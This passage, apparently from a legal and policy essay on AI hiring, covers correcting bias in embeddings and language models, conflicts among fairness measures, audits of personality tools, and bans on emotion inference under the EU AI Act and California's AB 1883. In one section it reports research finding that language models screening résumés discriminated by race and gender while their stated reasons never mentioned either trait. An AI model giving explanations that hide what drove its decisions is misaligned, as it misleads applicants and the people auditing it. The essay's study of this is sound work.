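A vendor can also leave the words in place and change how the software represents them. In an embedding, each word is a vector, and the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" gives a rough gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues use this difference in a widely used definition of a word's gender bias, *w* · (*he* − *she*), where *w* is the word's vector and all vectors are scaled to the same length. A positive result means the word is closer to "he". Their correction removes this component from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and makes each of them equally distant from both words in pairs like "he" and "she".

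Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this correction hides most of the bias without removing it. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the correction and trained a classifier on the corrected vectors for 1,000 of them. It identified the original association of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for uncorrected vectors. Another method trains the embedding so that most gender information collects in one coordinate, which developers can drop. The classifier was right 96.5% of the time on those vectors.

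The correction fails because words associated with the same gender stay close to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could use these clusters to favour men without processing an openly gendered word. When Parasurama and Sedoc tried debiased embeddings on the résumés in their study, the gender score fell only from 0.68 to 0.67.

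### Adjusting scores and training

If the inputs are too hard to clean, a vendor can adjust the results. The most direct way is within-group scoring, which ranks applicants only against others in the same group and selects, say, the top 10% of each. The US Employment Service did this with a general aptitude test it had developed in the 1940s, reporting separate percentiles for Black, Hispanic and other applicants. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues note in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) that this may in theory be the best way to equalise selection rates, because it keeps the order of applicants within each group.

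It is also illegal in the United States. The Department of Justice challenged the practice in 1986, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. American law forbids both unjustified disparate impact and disparate treatment, which means treating individuals differently because of a protected trait. An employer can therefore break one rule while trying to comply with the other.

Some vendors use people's race and gender to reduce bias while building a model, but the finished model does not receive this information. Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 companies that sold software-based assessments in April 2019. Fifteen made at least a vague reference to bias, but only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance, and three named the four-fifths rule. Several described the same procedure, in which the vendor builds a model, compares the pass rates of different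 groups, removes features that correlate with the protected trait or reduces their weight, and tests again. In 2019 the researchers knew of no court case that had tested whether this was lawful.

HireVue and pymetrics said the procedure could greatly reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy. That is plausible when the removed feature adds little to the prediction. Removing a feature that carries useful information makes the ranking within each group less accurate. Within-group scoring would avoid this loss.

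*What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2019) examines the same two American vendors in the British market. Pymetrics compared both its individual game scores and its final score by age, gender and ethnicity. In its patent, the company reported no statistically significant differences in the final score, which is weaker than showing that the groups scored the same. Both vendors defined bias by the US guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, but sold their products in Britain, where equality law is different and data protection rights are much stronger. A British employer could easily assume that a tool corrected to meet an American rule of thumb also satisfied the employer's own legal duties.

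### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest way to correct bias in a language model is to add an instruction to the prompt, and early studies found that this worked. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple tests, where the model received little more than a résumé and a request for a decision, the racial and gender gaps were close to zero.

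When Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and text from its careers page, the same instructions stopped working. With details about Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black applicants for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same résumés. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women over men, usually by less. Meta's text mentioned diversity, but deleting those phrases left gaps of similar size.

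Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning also did not help detect the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of the explanations mentioned either trait, and they contained only ordinary comments about skills and experience.

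Other experiments also found no reliable benefit from adding instructions to the prompt. In the Japanese study, an instruction to ignore the applicant's name and gender reduced the advantage for women from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that could be due to chance, though the researchers tried only one wording. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a statement in favour of diversity and a request for reasons, and neither reliably reduced bias. The request for reasons also made models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Tan and colleagues found that asking for reasons helped some models and made others worse.

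Most of these models are no longer the newest, and Vohra and Ravikiran's audit suggests that the best current ones have little name bias left for an instruction to correct. For other kinds of bias, however, an employer that changes its job advert or asks for a stricter shortlist may still undo a correction that worked when the vendor tested it.

### Editing a model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's calculations. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers ran short texts about people of different races and genders through a model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* of length one. They also calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. When the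 model later processes a résumé, the edit changes each activation *v* to

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

If the average value is 2 for one group and 6 for the other, the edit sets every applicant's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did this for both race and gender at every layer.

In tests on four open models, the remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés that deleting names would not fix, where the only clue to race was an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured applicants from the first two, and the edit largely removed the difference even though the researchers had derived the edit from other texts. The edit also lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge,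 by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models.

Gonen and Goldberg's objection applies here in part, since removing one direction may leave traces of race or gender elsewhere in the activations. But Karvonen and Marks judged their edit by the decisions it produced, which matter more to an applicant than whether some trace remains. They compared only Black with White applicants and men with women, so they did not test age or disability, and most of their tests lacked a detailed job description. Dialect prejudice would need its own test, especially since neither larger models nor human feedback removed it in earlier work.

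Access may be a bigger obstacle, because only someone with a copy of the model's internal numbers can make the edit. A vendor that rents a closed model has to rely on the model's maker to do it. Researchers are still looking for better methods. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) compares activations on pairs of prompts to find individual neurons that react to a person's group, without further training. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks discuss, roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt changed.

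### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a vendor could adjust its software at will. It would still have to decide what to equalise, and some of the obvious aims are incompatible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the relationship:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In screening, a positive result means the applicant passes. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of passing applicants who are qualified. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of qualified applicants whom the software rejects. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unqualified applicants whom it passes.

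The formula follows from counting applicants. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, with 50 qualified in group A and 30 in group B, and the software has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10 | 6 |
| PPV | 40/50 = 0.80 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
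| FNR | 10/50 = 0.20 | 6/30 = 0.20 |
| FPR | 10/50 = 0.20 | 6/70 = 0.086 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Applicants who pass are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, and qualified applicants have the same chance of passing. Yet an unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to pass as one from group B. The impact ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold.

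Equalising the selection rates would disrupt the other measures. If the vendor passes 50 people from group B, at most 30 of them can be qualified, so the PPV cannot exceed 0.6. If it passes only 30 from group A, it rejects at least 20 of the 50 qualified applicants, and the FNR rises to at least 0.4. The conflict between PPV and the error rates disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the software makes no mistakes. Even software that made no mistakes would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

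Chouldechova wrote about criminal justice, where this had caused a public dispute. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have received a high-risk score from a tool called COMPAS. Its maker replied that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were accurate, because the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so equal predictive value had to come with unequal error rates.

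Separate cut-offs can equalise the error rates, but they make a pass weaker evidence that someone is qualified in the group with the lower cut-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with the same base rates of 50% and 30% and a score that means the same probability in both groups. With one cut-off at 0.50, the software rejects 28.2% of qualified people in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 reduces its rate to 26.6% and makes the false positive rates nearly equal too. But those figures imply that only about 54% of the people who pass in the second group are qualified, compared with 73% in the first. In the United States, using a different cut-off for each race would also conflict with the 1991 ban.

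Equal error rates can be a poor sign of fair treatment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses data on pretrial detention to show that a group's false positive rate can fall when predictions about that group get worse. In hiring, the rate would also fall if many more plainly unqualified members of a group applied and the software rejected them all, even though it treated everyone else the same as before.

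In practice, employers do not know the base rates. Raghavan and colleagues point out that vendors often rely on performance reviews, which can be biased against minorities, and that no such data exist for the people an employer turned down. A recorded difference between 50% and 30% may partly reflect the reviewers' bias. People who believe this have good reason to prefer equal selection rates, while people who trust the reviews may prefer equal predictive value, and more engineering will not resolve that disagreement.

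### Equal selection rates and validity

Equal selection rates do not make a score valid. A lottery can produce them without identifying who would be a good payroll clerk. Amazon's tool treated men and women differently and also predicted badly, and correcting the unequal treatment would not have stopped it from recommending unqualified people.

American rules give vendors a reason to focus on selection rates. The federal guidelines require proof that a hiring tool is valid only if it has a disparate impact, so when a vendor's product satisfies the four-fifths rule, its customers can avoid having to prove legally that it works. Raghavan and colleagues found that most vendors' websites did not make clear whether or how the vendors validated their models. One company, Good&Co, published fairly rigorous studies of its personality test but nothing similar for the algorithm that used the results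 to recommend people for "culture fit".

A system can also be valid for one group and nearly useless for another, a fault called differential validity. Suppose it passes 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, but the men it passes are the 40 best, while the women are picked more or less at random. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but many of the best women are rejected. Raghavan and colleagues recommend that vendors check for this, and note that the legal emphasis on selection rates gives them little reason to.

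A correction may also fail when another employer uses the software, because selection rates depend on who applies. Suppose a résumé scorer gives extra points for a driving licence. If nearly everyone who applies to the first employer has one, the points make no difference and the vendor finds no gap. At a second employer, where fewer disabled applicants have a licence, the same points lower their chances. To show how applicant pools can differ, Raghavan and colleagues compare recent graduates seeking sales jobs in Michigan with people without a high-school diploma seeking warehouse jobs in New York. Even the corrected pymetrics models had low impact ratios for Black applicants in some positions.

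### Searching for less discriminatory models

The case for technical correction is stronger than these failures suggest, because software is easier than people to correct and to test on a large scale. If a correction works, the vendor can apply it to every later applicant. PredictiveHire, one of the vendors in Raghavan and colleagues' study, claimed that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable". "Hence fixable" goes too far, but being able to test for bias is a real advantage over human judgement, provided somebody has access to the software. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues point out that unions, courts and regulators can at least partly see and challenge biased hiring by people, while bias inside closed software may go unnoticed.

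Reducing a disparity does not always make a model less accurate. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, with 50 qualified people in each group, and two models that each make 40 mistakes. The first wrongly rejects 20 women and wrongly passes 20 men, so it selects 70 men and 30 women. The second wrongly rejects ten people and wrongly passes ten in each group, so it selects 50 men and 50 women. Both models classify 80% of applicants correctly, but the first has an impact ratio of 0.43 and the second has a ratio of 1.

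Computer scientists call the existence of many equally accurate models "model multiplicity". Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that, because of it, developers can almost always find a model with less disparate impact and no meaningful loss of performance. Developers already try many combinations of features and settings to improve accuracy, and they could compare disparities at the same time. Black and colleagues describe how an independent monitor of the lender Upstart found models with similar performance and smaller disparities without exploring every option.

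In American law, a plaintiff can defeat an employer's defence by showing that another procedure would have served the business as well with less disparate impact. Black and colleagues want companies to make a reasonable search for such a procedure themselves before using a model, since they have the data and expertise that a rejected applicant lacks. They admit that a search may find only a small improvement. A model that makes few mistakes leaves little room to redistribute them, and nobody knows in advance which changes will help most.

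Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that finding a less discriminatory model of equal quality is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They argue that this should rarely matter in practice. In their experiments, randomly generating alternative models sometimes reduced disparities on new data without lowering accuracy.

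It is harder to prove that an alternative is really as good. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can measure accuracy only on old data. Laufer and colleagues describe a useless rule that selects exactly the successful people in the old data and everybody in the new data. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data. They conclude that courts need a standard of reasonableness, because no purely numerical test can exclude such rules.

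The search is also easier for some products than for others. A vendor that trains its own scoring model can produce hundreds of versions, while one that rents a language model can mainly compare models, prompts and cut-offs. Either way, "equally accurate" means equally good at predicting the outcome the vendor chose. If that outcome is a biased performance review, the less discriminatory model may still reproduce part of the reviewer's bias.

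### Faults that leave a choice for law

A vendor can probably correct a fault when it can identify the affected group, measure the effect and change the part that causes it. This is true of bias triggered by names and of some transcription errors, since a vendor can replace a speech recogniser that performs badly for a particular group. The law can help by making someone responsible for the correction, which matters when one company notices the fault and only another can fix it.

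Other features carry information about both the job and the applicant's group. A second language may help someone serve customers and also reveal their ethnicity. A two-year gap in employment may mean that an applicant's skills are out of date, or that she was ill. A vendor can delete the gap from the record, but deciding whether employers should be allowed to consider it requires judging how much predictive value justifies excluding disabled people. Congress made a similar choice in 1991, when it decided that equal selection rates did not justify scoring people differently by race.

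Engineers have no standard for correcting a score that lacks validity. If nobody has shown that an applicant's tone of voice predicts how well she will do the job, equalising men's and women's scores only spreads the arbitrary rejections more evenly. The vendor needs evidence that the score predicts job performance, and legislators have to decide whether employers may use it on applicants before that evidence exists.

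## Banning particular uses

When nobody has shown that a hiring score predicts job performance, the simplest legal response is to forbid employers to use it. Existing bans are narrow. The European Union forbids employers to infer applicants' emotions from their faces or voices, and California will forbid similar inferences about employees from January 2027. Neither law stops an employer from scoring a résumé for personality, although an audit of two such tools found serious faults. The case for a ban is strong for software that is supposed to detect someone's character or feelings, but much weaker for software that checks whether an applicant meets the stated requirements of a job.

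### An earlier debate among researchers

By 2020, NLP researchers were arguing about which uses of their work should be off limits. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) discussed a case from prison sentencing, not hiring. Another team had trained a model on Chinese court records to predict the prison term for each charge against a defendant, and had published the work at a major NLP conference. Leins and colleagues asked whether the conference should have accepted the paper and who should have made that decision.

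Leins and colleagues objected that the other team had removed only defendants' first names, which left many people identifiable, and that the paper mentioned no ethical review. Better procedures could fix those faults. But they also suggested that decisions about a person's freedom may need more consideration than an algorithm can give, in which case courts should not use one at all. This second objection would apply even to a model trained on perfect data and used as intended.

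They were less sure who should enforce such a limit. They doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, had the resources to act as an ethical gatekeeper, or that it should try. A conference can reject a paper, but stopping a company from building the same system takes legislation. Leins and colleagues mention a French law that makes it a crime to analyse judges' decisions with algorithms, punishable by up to five years in prison.

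Their argument applies only partly to hiring. Losing a job opportunity is serious, but not the same as losing one's liberty, so the stakes alone do not justify a ban. Anyone who wants to ban hiring software also has to show that something is wrong with how it works.

### The argument for prohibition

The best general argument for banning language technology in screening has six premises:

1. Applicants' language reveals which groups they belong to.
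2. The resulting bias is hard to detect and remove.
3. Some of the inferences that employers buy lack validity.
4. Applicants cannot see the system or refuse it.
5. The system's errors repeat across many applicants and employers.
6. Weaker rules, such as audits or notice, would not prevent the harm.

If all six premises are true, the law should forbid the use. The last premise is easy to overlook, but without it the other five support regulation in general rather than a ban in particular.

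Parasurama and Sedoc found that language reveals group membership even without names and gendered words. But a recruiter who reads a résumé sees many of the same clues, so this premise alone would also count against letting people read applications. The premise matters only if the software then treats the groups differently.

How hard the bias is to detect and remove depends on what triggers it. The best current models show almost no bias based on names, and Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced racial gaps by editing a model's internal calculations. Dialect bias has been more persistent, but Törnberg detected it with only a few short texts and without looking inside the model, so it is not especially hard to find if someone tests for it. The greater difficulty is that employers and applicants often have no access to the system, and the vendor may never run the test.

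Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) note in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* that job seekers rarely have a choice about automated screening and that employers typically do not tell them about it. A law can require employers to give notice and offer another way to apply, so applicants' lack of choice and notice supports a ban only if those requirements would not work. They might not, because someone who badly needs a job may be afraid to ask for special treatment.

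Errors can also repeat across employers that use the same vendor, as the pymetrics records suggest. This repetition makes a bad inference more harmful, but it is not evidence that the inference is bad, because good decisions would repeat too.

Validity is the most important premise for a ban. If a score has no connection with job performance, the employer gains nothing from it, every rejection it causes is arbitrary, and society loses very little by banning it. But validity varies greatly between uses. A program that checks whether an accountant has the required licence is obviously relevant to the job, whereas one that infers "dominance" from a résumé needs evidence of such a connection. The argument therefore supports banning particular inferences, but not removing all language technology from screening.

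### Inferring character from appearance and voice

Physiognomy is the old practice of judging people's character from their face or body. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) argue that some modern software revives it. Their definition, which *Facing Identity* (2024) quotes, covers software that uses physical or behavioural characteristics to infer or rank things such as a person's character, abilities, protected status or future. Because it includes behavioural characteristics, the definition covers voice as well as appearance.

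Stark and Hutson want lawmakers to declare these systems unfair and deceptive in themselves, prohibit them through biometric privacy laws, and keep them out of places that serve the public. They think procedural rules on fairness and transparency do little to address the problem. An employer could tell applicants that it judges honesty by the shape of the jaw, and equalise the results between groups, but the judgement would still be baseless.

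Many critics of the technology share their scientific objection. Hutson, George and colleagues (2021) write in *Public (AI)ccomodations* that no scientific consensus supports inferring inner characteristics or future outcomes from facial expressions and body movements. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning*, the AI Now Institute quotes Crawford and colleagues, who say physiognomy fell out of favour because of its association with Nazi race science. They see the same ideas returning in software that claims to detect what people feel or what type of person they are.

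A legal ban would need a tighter definition than Stark and Hutson's. Taken literally, theirs covers typing tests, which infer an ability from behaviour but are defensible because they measure the task itself. The objection applies to software that infers a trait from a sign with no established connection to it. Automated interviews can fail even on plain skills. Rhea and colleagues describe how the journalist Hilke Schellmann, a member of their team, tested phone interview software that gave "English competency" scores to a candidate who spoke only German or Chinese.

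In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan object more broadly to "predictive optimisation", which means using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. A system that forecasts job performance from an interview counts, even if it never mentions character. They argue that social outcomes are hard to predict, that the outcome in the data often differs from the one the decision-maker cares about, and that people have little chance to contest the result. They want developers and users to justify these systems before using them. Their objection covers far more hiring software than a ban on physiognomy would, including tools that may predict performance moderately well, so it is a better argument for requiring developers and users to provide evidence than for a ban.

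### An audit of two personality tools

Humantic AI and Crystal estimate an applicant's personality from the text of a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Both use DiSC, a scheme with four traits that Crystal calls dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic also scores the Big Five, a model that psychologists have studied much more thoroughly. An employer can describe an ideal candidate and have either tool rank applicants by how closely they match. Crystal claimed that 90% of Fortune 500 companies used its products, though not necessarily for hiring. The DiSC website advises against using the scores to screen applicants.

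Rhea and colleagues tested whether these tools gave the same person similar scores when nothing relevant had changed. Psychologists call this reliability. A score must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable score can still be invalid. For example, measuring applicants' height gives consistent results but doesn't show who would be a good payroll clerk.

The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University. Of these, 89 supplied a résumé, 92 a LinkedIn profile and 32 a Twitter account. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the team paid for access to both tools and submitted different versions of the students' material. They compared the results with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are. For *n* people with no ties, the formula is

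ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks. A result of 1 means that the order is identical, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. Rhea and colleagues took their standard from a psychometrics textbook, which sets 0.90 as the bare minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals and recommends 0.95. The table gives the range across traits.

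| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.177 to 0.712 |
| Same résumé about a month later | Identical scores | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

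Crystal sometimes gave the same résumé a very different score when it was saved as a PDF instead of plain text. Two students' steadiness scores roughly doubled, from about 30 to 60, while two others' fell by about half. Scores differed even more between résumés and LinkedIn profiles. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.233 between the two sources would mean that two students kept the same order only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Crystal scored both documents on the same day, so the students' personalities had not changed. The documents do contain different text, but both tools let employers rank applicants scored from résumés against applicants scored from LinkedIn.

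Humantic's results came from how its tool handled LinkedIn links. When a résumé contained one, the tool seemed to ignore the résumé and use the profile. It also connected the profile to any email address in the document, then gave the same scores to later documents with that address, even if they were otherwise blank. In one case, it connected a student's profile to the email address of the student's reference. The researchers could also change a linked profile's score by submitting a résumé with words such as "sneaky" and "adversarial". Among the 27 students whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn, the correlations between résumé and profile scores ranged from −0.310 to 0.297.

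The applicants had no effective way to refuse. Humantic's website offered an opt-out, but after the researchers entered participants' details there, the old scores remained and a new account could still generate more scores.

The audit was limited to students from one university and similar fields, and the researchers did not examine hiring decisions or the tools' scores for job fit. Both products may have changed since 2021. Some LinkedIn profiles probably changed over the 7 to 10 months, though a new job should not greatly alter someone's personality.

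Rhea and colleagues conclude that employers cannot treat the tools as valid for high-stakes decisions. This is reasonable, but low reliability does not prove that the scores contain no useful information. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.233 still allows a correlation of up to 0.48 with job performance. The vendors had not shown any such correlation, and they advertised accuracy of 80% or more without explaining how they had measured it.

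Conventional personality tests have problems too. Rhea and colleagues cite a 1965 review that found little evidence for using them in hiring, and a 2007 article that called their ability to predict performance disappointing, although some psychologists accept the Big Five for use in hiring. If a legislature banned only the software, employers could go back to weakly supported questionnaires. But an applicant who fills in a questionnaire at least knows she is taking a personality test.

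### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has forbidden companies to sell or use AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban was a late addition. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) points out that it did not appear in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The Act's preamble cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

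The ban mentions the workplace but not recruitment. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* fill this gap by including applicants during selection and new staff on probation. The guidelines do not bind courts, but companies and regulators are likely to follow them.

The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. This includes facial expressions, voice, posture and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. An employer therefore cannot use software to infer nervousness from an applicant's voice, but can use it to infer enthusiasm from her cover letter.

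In spoken interviews, the ban covers a tool that infers emotions from an applicant's pitch or pace. It probably doesn't cover a tool that analyses only the words in an automatic transcript, though the Commission's example of permitted text analysis concerns a written article. This is the most important gap for language technology, because many interview tools already work from transcripts.

The Commission draws several other lines:

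- Software may record that someone is smiling, but it may not conclude that she is happy.
- A vendor cannot avoid the ban by describing anger as an "attitude".
- Pain and fatigue are physical states, so a system that detects a tired driver is legal.
- A call centre may analyse its customers' emotions. It may analyse its employees' emotions only for training, and the results must not reach HR or affect how it assesses them.
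- The medical exception covers devices such as aids for autistic employees, but excludes general monitoring for stress or burnout.
- The safety exception protects life and health and does not cover theft or fraud.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, whereas the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission interprets the ban as covering both, but the Forum considers this unclear. This would matter to an employer that wanted to predict from video calls which employees planned to resign. It is also unclear whether the ban covers moods, or a meeting transcription tool that detects emotions only as a secondary function.

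A related ban prohibits companies from using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The Commission gives the example of software that claims to deduce race from someone's voice. The list omits sex, age, disability and personality, and the ban does not cover guesses about ethnicity from a written name. Text-based tools like Humantic and Crystal fall outside both bans but must still meet the EU's rules for permitted hiring systems.

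Regulators had some power over emotion inference before the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop. Under the ban, regulators no longer have to make that case each time. The ban may have little effect on current hiring, since the ICO found no British employer that used biometric data to detect applicants' emotions, but it is easier to prohibit a practice before companies depend on it.

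### California's AB 1883

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026, along with a law that limits automated dismissal, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). AB 1883 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data, which come from measuring activity in the nervous system.

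The law covers private and public employers. It defines a surveillance tool as anything that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour other than through direct observation by a person. Unlike the EU ban, it does not require the inference to come from biometric data. Software that searches employees' emails for signs of frustration therefore appears to be illegal in California, while the Commission's guidelines would allow it.

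But the Californian law protects employees and does not mention applicants, so an employer can still infer the emotions of someone who applies from outside the company. A current employee who applies for a promotion should have protection, because she is still an employee during the interview.

| Practice | EU AI Act | California AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring an applicant's emotions from voice | Forbidden | Not covered |
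| Inferring an applicant's emotions from a cover letter | Not covered | Not covered |
| Inferring an employee's emotions from voice | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Inferring an employee's emotions from emails | Not covered | Probably forbidden |
| Scoring an applicant's personality from a résumé | Not covered | Not covered |

AB 1883 also exempts some aircraft, space, military and national security work where federal rules or contracts make a tool reasonably necessary. Its wording on safety is confusing. It does not prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could argue that this permits emotion inference for safety. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* (2026), interprets it more narrowly, as allowing only safety tools that do nothing the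 law bans.

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation. This is trivial for a large company unless a court counts each employee or each use as a separate violation, which Barnes & Thornburg considers possible.

*AB 1883*, an April 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier version of the bill that also protected independent contractors and let workers enforce the law themselves. That version prohibited inferences from a person's gait or about legally protected activity, such as union organising, and allowed facial recognition only for unlocking devices and secure areas. Legislators removed all of these provisions, some of which business groups had called unworkable. The final law is clearer but covers fewer people and practices.

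### HireVue's withdrawal of facial analysis

Companies sometimes abandon a practice before the law requires it. In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces in video interviews. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, had complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. HireVue said its own research had found that facial analysis no longer added much to what it could learn from applicants' words.

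HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis supports the case for banning it, because the company had sold it for years and decided it was not worth keeping. But the decision did not bind other vendors, and HireVue could reverse it. The company also continued to score what applicants said, and relying more on language could make the assessment worse for applicants who speak a stigmatised dialect.

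### Objections to bans

Opponents of bans can fairly point out that human judgement is biased too. If a ban stops software from estimating an applicant's enthusiasm, a recruiter will probably estimate it by intuition, which no current or proposed law prevents. American employers have also discriminated more than the best current models do, at least on the basis of names. This is a good objection to banning all automated screening, but a weaker one to banning emotion or personality scores, because employers can instead ask applicants to perform a task from the job. Such scores can also make a recruiter's intuition seem scientific when it is not, which makes it harder for an applicant to challenge.

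Bans may also remove useful tools. A coalition of business groups told the California committee that the bill could prohibit software that detects shouting or calls for help, identifies unsafe driving, or flags inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Supporters replied that employers could do these things in other ways. Some of the groups' other examples, such as using gait analysis to organise a warehouse, no longer applied after legislators narrowed the bill. Exceptions like the EU's can protect medical and safety uses. In hiring, the best evidence of benefits comes from experiments in which AI interviewed applicants and people made the decisions, and a ban on inferring emotions would still allow this.

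A harder objection to answer is that companies can easily avoid a ban by changing the label. A vendor that cannot sell an "enthusiasm" score might call it "communication style" or "customer focus". The Commission anticipated this when it specified that the label "attitude" does not avoid the ban, but regulators would have to examine what each new score measures. Broader wording risks banning too much. Californian local governments feared that the April bill's ban on inferences about protected activity could cover security cameras, identity badges and Slack, and business groups pointed out that a camera cannot switch itself off during a strike. Legislators can reduce both problems by defining the forbidden inference in general terms and listing examples of what is and is not banned, as the Commission's guidelines do.

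General language models make bans harder to enforce because a recruiter can paste a transcript into one and ask whether the applicant seems anxious, without buying an emotion recognition product. An earlier version of AB 1883 applied to tools "capable of" the forbidden inference, which could have covered any surveillance tool that included a general language model. The final version forbids employers to use a tool to make that inference. The EU Act similarly forbids the use, so an employer can break the law with a model that its maker sells legally. Banning the use rather than the tool is the right approach, but a regulator would need records of the prompts to prove what the employer had asked for.

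Even those records would not reveal every banned inference. If a recruiter asks a language model only for an overall rating, the model may still mark the applicant down because she sounds unhappy or undisciplined, even if neither the prompt nor the answer mentions her emotions or personality. The model's written reasons might not reveal the inference either, as Karvonen and Marks found with race and gender. Banning named inferences can remove products that advertise them, but it cannot stop a general model from making similar judgements unprompted.

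### Full bans, moratoriums and bans on inputs

A full ban on language technology in screening would close most of these gaps. It would also prohibit keyword search and programs that check for a required certificate, unless legislators wrote exceptions for them. Large employers would need many more recruiters, or would fall back on crude rules such as considering only graduates of certain universities. Applicants might face more arbitrary rejections as a result. The evidence that software does worse than people is too weak to justify a full ban, especially for simple checks of qualifications.

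A moratorium would forbid a use until someone showed that it was valid. This suits personality scores well, because the main complaint about them is that vendors have not provided evidence of their validity. It would put the burden of proof on the companies that hold the data, as Wang and colleagues want, and a vendor with a good product could eventually sell it.

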